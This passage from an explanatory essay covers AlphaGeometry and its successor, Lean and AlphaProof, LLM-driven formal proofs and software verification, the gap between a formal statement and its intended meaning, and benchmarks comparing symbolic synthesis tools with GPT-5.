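The induction over L(F) applies here as well. If every rule is sound, every fact the engine derives is true, however long the proof. The language model has no such guarantee, but a useless point only wastes time and cannot make a false statement provable, whereas a wrong program in NS-VQA usually led to a wrong answer. AlphaGeometry can therefore guess freely, and it keeps up to 512 sets of constructions as candidates at once.

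### Training on random diagrams

Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check. Trinh and colleagues used the engine to make training examples instead:

1. Software builds a random diagram from a hand-written list of constructions.
2. The engine deduces everything it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the software traces back which premises and steps the proof needed.
4. If the proof used a point that the fact itself doesn't depend on, that point becomes a construction for the language model to predict.

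Suppose a random diagram contains the triangle above and the midpoint D. The engine finds that the angles at B and C are equal. That fact involves only A, B and C, so the software removes D from the premises and makes constructing it the first step of the proof.

The team used 100,000 processors for three days to generate 100 million different theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed at least one extra construction. They trained the language model on all 100 million, then fine-tuned it on those 9 million. No one had to label the proofs by hand, but the proofs are only as reliable as the engine's rules.

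CLEVR's software also generated its own program labels, and systems trained on them did much worse on questions people wrote. AlphaGeometry avoided this problem because people translated each test problem into the system's formal language.

### 25 problems out of 30

The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students:

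| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, which turns geometry into polynomial equations | 10 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with algebra | 14 |
| Engine with algebra, GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine with algebra, hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist (estimate) | 25.9 |

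The algebra component doubled the number of problems the engine solved. Adding the trained language model then solved 11 more, while adding hand-written advice instead solved four more. A coach of the US Olympiad team recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to the problems from 2000 and 2015.

The results are also good evidence of productivity. None of the 30 problems appeared in the training data, and AlphaGeometry's average test proof was longer than about 99.95% of the training proofs. Johnson and colleagues' program generator failed on long questions because it had to write the whole program. AlphaGeometry's language model, by contrast, writes only the constructions, and the engine supplies the remaining steps.

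### Problems it can't state and problems it can't solve

The test left out every problem that AlphaGeometry's language could not express, so the score of 25 out of 30 doesn't measure coverage. Trinh and colleagues estimated coverage at 75% of IMO geometry problems, leaving out combinatorial geometry. The developers of its successor, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, counted all the geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 and found that the old language covered 66% and their new one 88%. They had split some problems in two, which made 50 in total:

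| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language can't state the problem | 17 | 6 |
| Stated but not solved | 6 | 2 |
| Solved | 27 | 42 |

Of the first system's 23 failures, 17 were therefore failures of expression, which more training or searching could not have fixed. The team extended the language by hand:

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions that ask for a value | find the angle between AB and CD |
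| Linear equations | one length is the sum of two others |
| Moving objects, in 11 patterns | as X moves, Z stays on a fixed circle |
| Points with three or more conditions | I is the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, and IA = 2 × IB |

The last addition was difficult because the old system built its diagrams one point at a time, each as the intersection of two lines or circles. That method doesn't work for a condition such as IA = 2 × IB, where I is the centre of triangle ABC's inscribed circle, because the condition holds only if the triangle has the right shape. The new system instead searches numerically for a diagram that meets all the conditions.

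The language still can't express three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or problems about n points, where n can be any number. Chervonyi and colleagues call extending it to cover these a substantial undertaking, and their appendix lists several pages of rules that the engine would need for inequalities alone.

The two problems that AlphaGeometry2 could express but not solve involve advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. In theory it could solve them without these techniques, but the proofs would be longer and need more extra points. A missing deduction rule can therefore make a proof harder to find without making it impossible, whereas the system can't attempt a problem at all if its language lacks a term needed to express it.

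The wider language doesn't explain all of the improvement. AlphaGeometry2 also has an engine over 300 times faster, stronger language models and several searches that share proven facts. It solved all 30 problems in the original test. Its 42 solutions out of 50 slightly exceed the average gold medallist's 40.9. It also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that never appeared there. The team had chosen only problems that could be stated in the language, so the language's coverage doesn't account for the ten failures.

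### Working from plain English

Someone still has to translate each problem. In the problem about the triangle with two equal sides, for example, the goal becomes

`eqangle b a b c c b c a`

This means the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. Chervonyi and colleagues gave Google's language model Gemini several dozen such translations as examples, and Gemini then translated 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language can express. At the 2025 IMO, the combined system solved the geometry problem from its English wording in 20 seconds.

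That year, experimental general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also solved it, along with four of the other five problems, and reached gold-medal scores. They worked entirely in natural language, so they could attempt problems that a geometry language can't express, but people had to read their proofs to check them.

The formal language seems to matter more for checking proofs than for proposing new points. When Chervonyi and colleagues translated their training data into English, the language model proposed points just as successfully. Their models could also write many valid proof steps without the symbolic engine, though not complete proofs. They concluded that symbolic tools would remain essential until language models became faster and stopped hallucinating.

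### Lean: a small core that can state most of mathematics

Lean, a programming language in which people can also state theorems and write proofs, is much broader than AlphaGeometry's formal language. Trinh and colleagues avoided Lean because describing most Olympiad geometry in it would have taken too much groundwork, although Chiatti and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry's proofs as being in Lean.

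Lean's core is a short, fixed list of rules for building typed expressions. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Applying this function is a typed step, much like applying `count` to a set of objects in CLEVR. A proof is correct if the types fit at every step, and a small program called the kernel checks this.

Users define everything else. No program in CLEVR's language can answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?", but Lean needs only one definition to express the missing concept:

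```
def HasUniqueShape (shape : Obj → Shape) (x : Obj) : Prop :=
  ∀ y, shape y = shape x → y = x
```

In words, any object y with the same shape as x is x itself. In a scene with two cubes and a cylinder, this is true only of the cylinder. Like the functions that DreamCoder learned, the definition adds no power to the language, since it can always be expanded. It works because Lean's core can already express "for every object". A fixed set of operators can therefore have very wide coverage, as Johnson and colleagues hoped when they suggested a Turing-complete set of modules. But Lean can't process images, so something else has to supply the objects' shapes.

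Coverage also depends on which definitions people have already written. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that Lean's main library lacked so much geometry, including material on inscribed circles, that many Olympiad questions were impractical even to state. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry2 therefore attempted the geometry problem and AlphaProof attempted the other five. Together they reached the silver-medal standard, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

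A broader language also makes proofs harder to find. Wu's method can in principle decide any geometry statement about equalities, although it is often too slow in practice. No method can decide every statement in Lean. The kernel checks finished proofs, but a person or an AI system has to find them.

### Proofs of 2026

Language models have become very good at this. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in a few lines of Lean:

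```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof took 129 pages of advanced mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and required no new operators in Lean's core. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* reported on November 21 that more than 175,000 modules had passed formal checks, including some by two independent verifiers, and that further tests and mathematicians' assessment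 were still to come.

The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. AlphaGeometry's engine likewise makes it safe to use an unreliable language model.

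### Proving the right statement

The checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a programmer tries to verify a sorting function by proving that its output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list would also pass, so the statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Even a careful translation into a formal language can lose part of a problem's meaning. A 2004 IMO problem requires a proof that a point P lies between B and C, but AlphaGeometry proved only that P lies on the line through B and C. Experts wrote the Lean statements for AlphaProof's 2024 IMO problems by hand.

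The difficulty grows with software, because a proof also depends on a formal model of how the program behaves. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to choosing the model, the assumptions and the properties to prove. Their company, Runtime Verification, works on such specifications and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but the sorting example shows the problem is real. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For instance, one of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the programs give the right results.

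### Specialised tools against GPT-5

When a formal statement exists, a specialised symbolic tool may still be a better choice than a general model. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, March 2026) compares the two kinds of system on writing programs that must meet a formal specification. In one of the four tasks, the program is a state machine that has to obey rules about time, such as "every request eventually gets a response". In another, the tool or model fills gaps in a protocol for coordinating several computers, using only expressions that a given grammar allows.

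| Task | Problems | Solved by symbolic tool | Solved by GPT-5 | Average time, symbolic tool (s) | Average time, GPT-5 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | 433 | 396 | 229 | 4.6 | 107.0 |
| Expressions that follow a grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 1.8 | 28.7 |
| Gaps in protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 70.9 | 102.2 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39.1 | 48.3 |

The times cover only solved problems. Each task had a different symbolic tool, and all ran on ordinary processors. GPT-5 was slightly ahead on one task, level on another and far behind on state machines. The state machine comparison slightly favors the symbolic tool, because the separate checker ran out of time on 42 of its 396 solutions, but the other 354 still far exceed GPT-5's 229.

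GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, with limits on time and output. On state machines, it reached the output limit in 72 cases, and the checker timed out in another 41. Even if all 113 had been correct, GPT-5 would have solved 342 problems, fewer than the tool's 354 confirmed solutions. But another 51 answers had syntax errors, and more attempts could have fixed some of those.

The protocol task also shows that a fixed list of operators can make problems harder to solve. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the requirement to follow the grammar, GPT-5 solved 149 problems instead of 136. The symbolic tool solved 140, but it still had to follow the grammar. The tool solved 16 protocol problems that neither GPT-5 nor a smaller language model could, and the language models solved 17 that the tool couldn't. Egolf and colleagues suggest running both kinds of system in parallel.

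GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has much stronger successors, so its scores don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do. The speed gap may last longer, since the symbolic tools were about 23 times as fast on state machines and 16 times as fast on grammar-based expressions.
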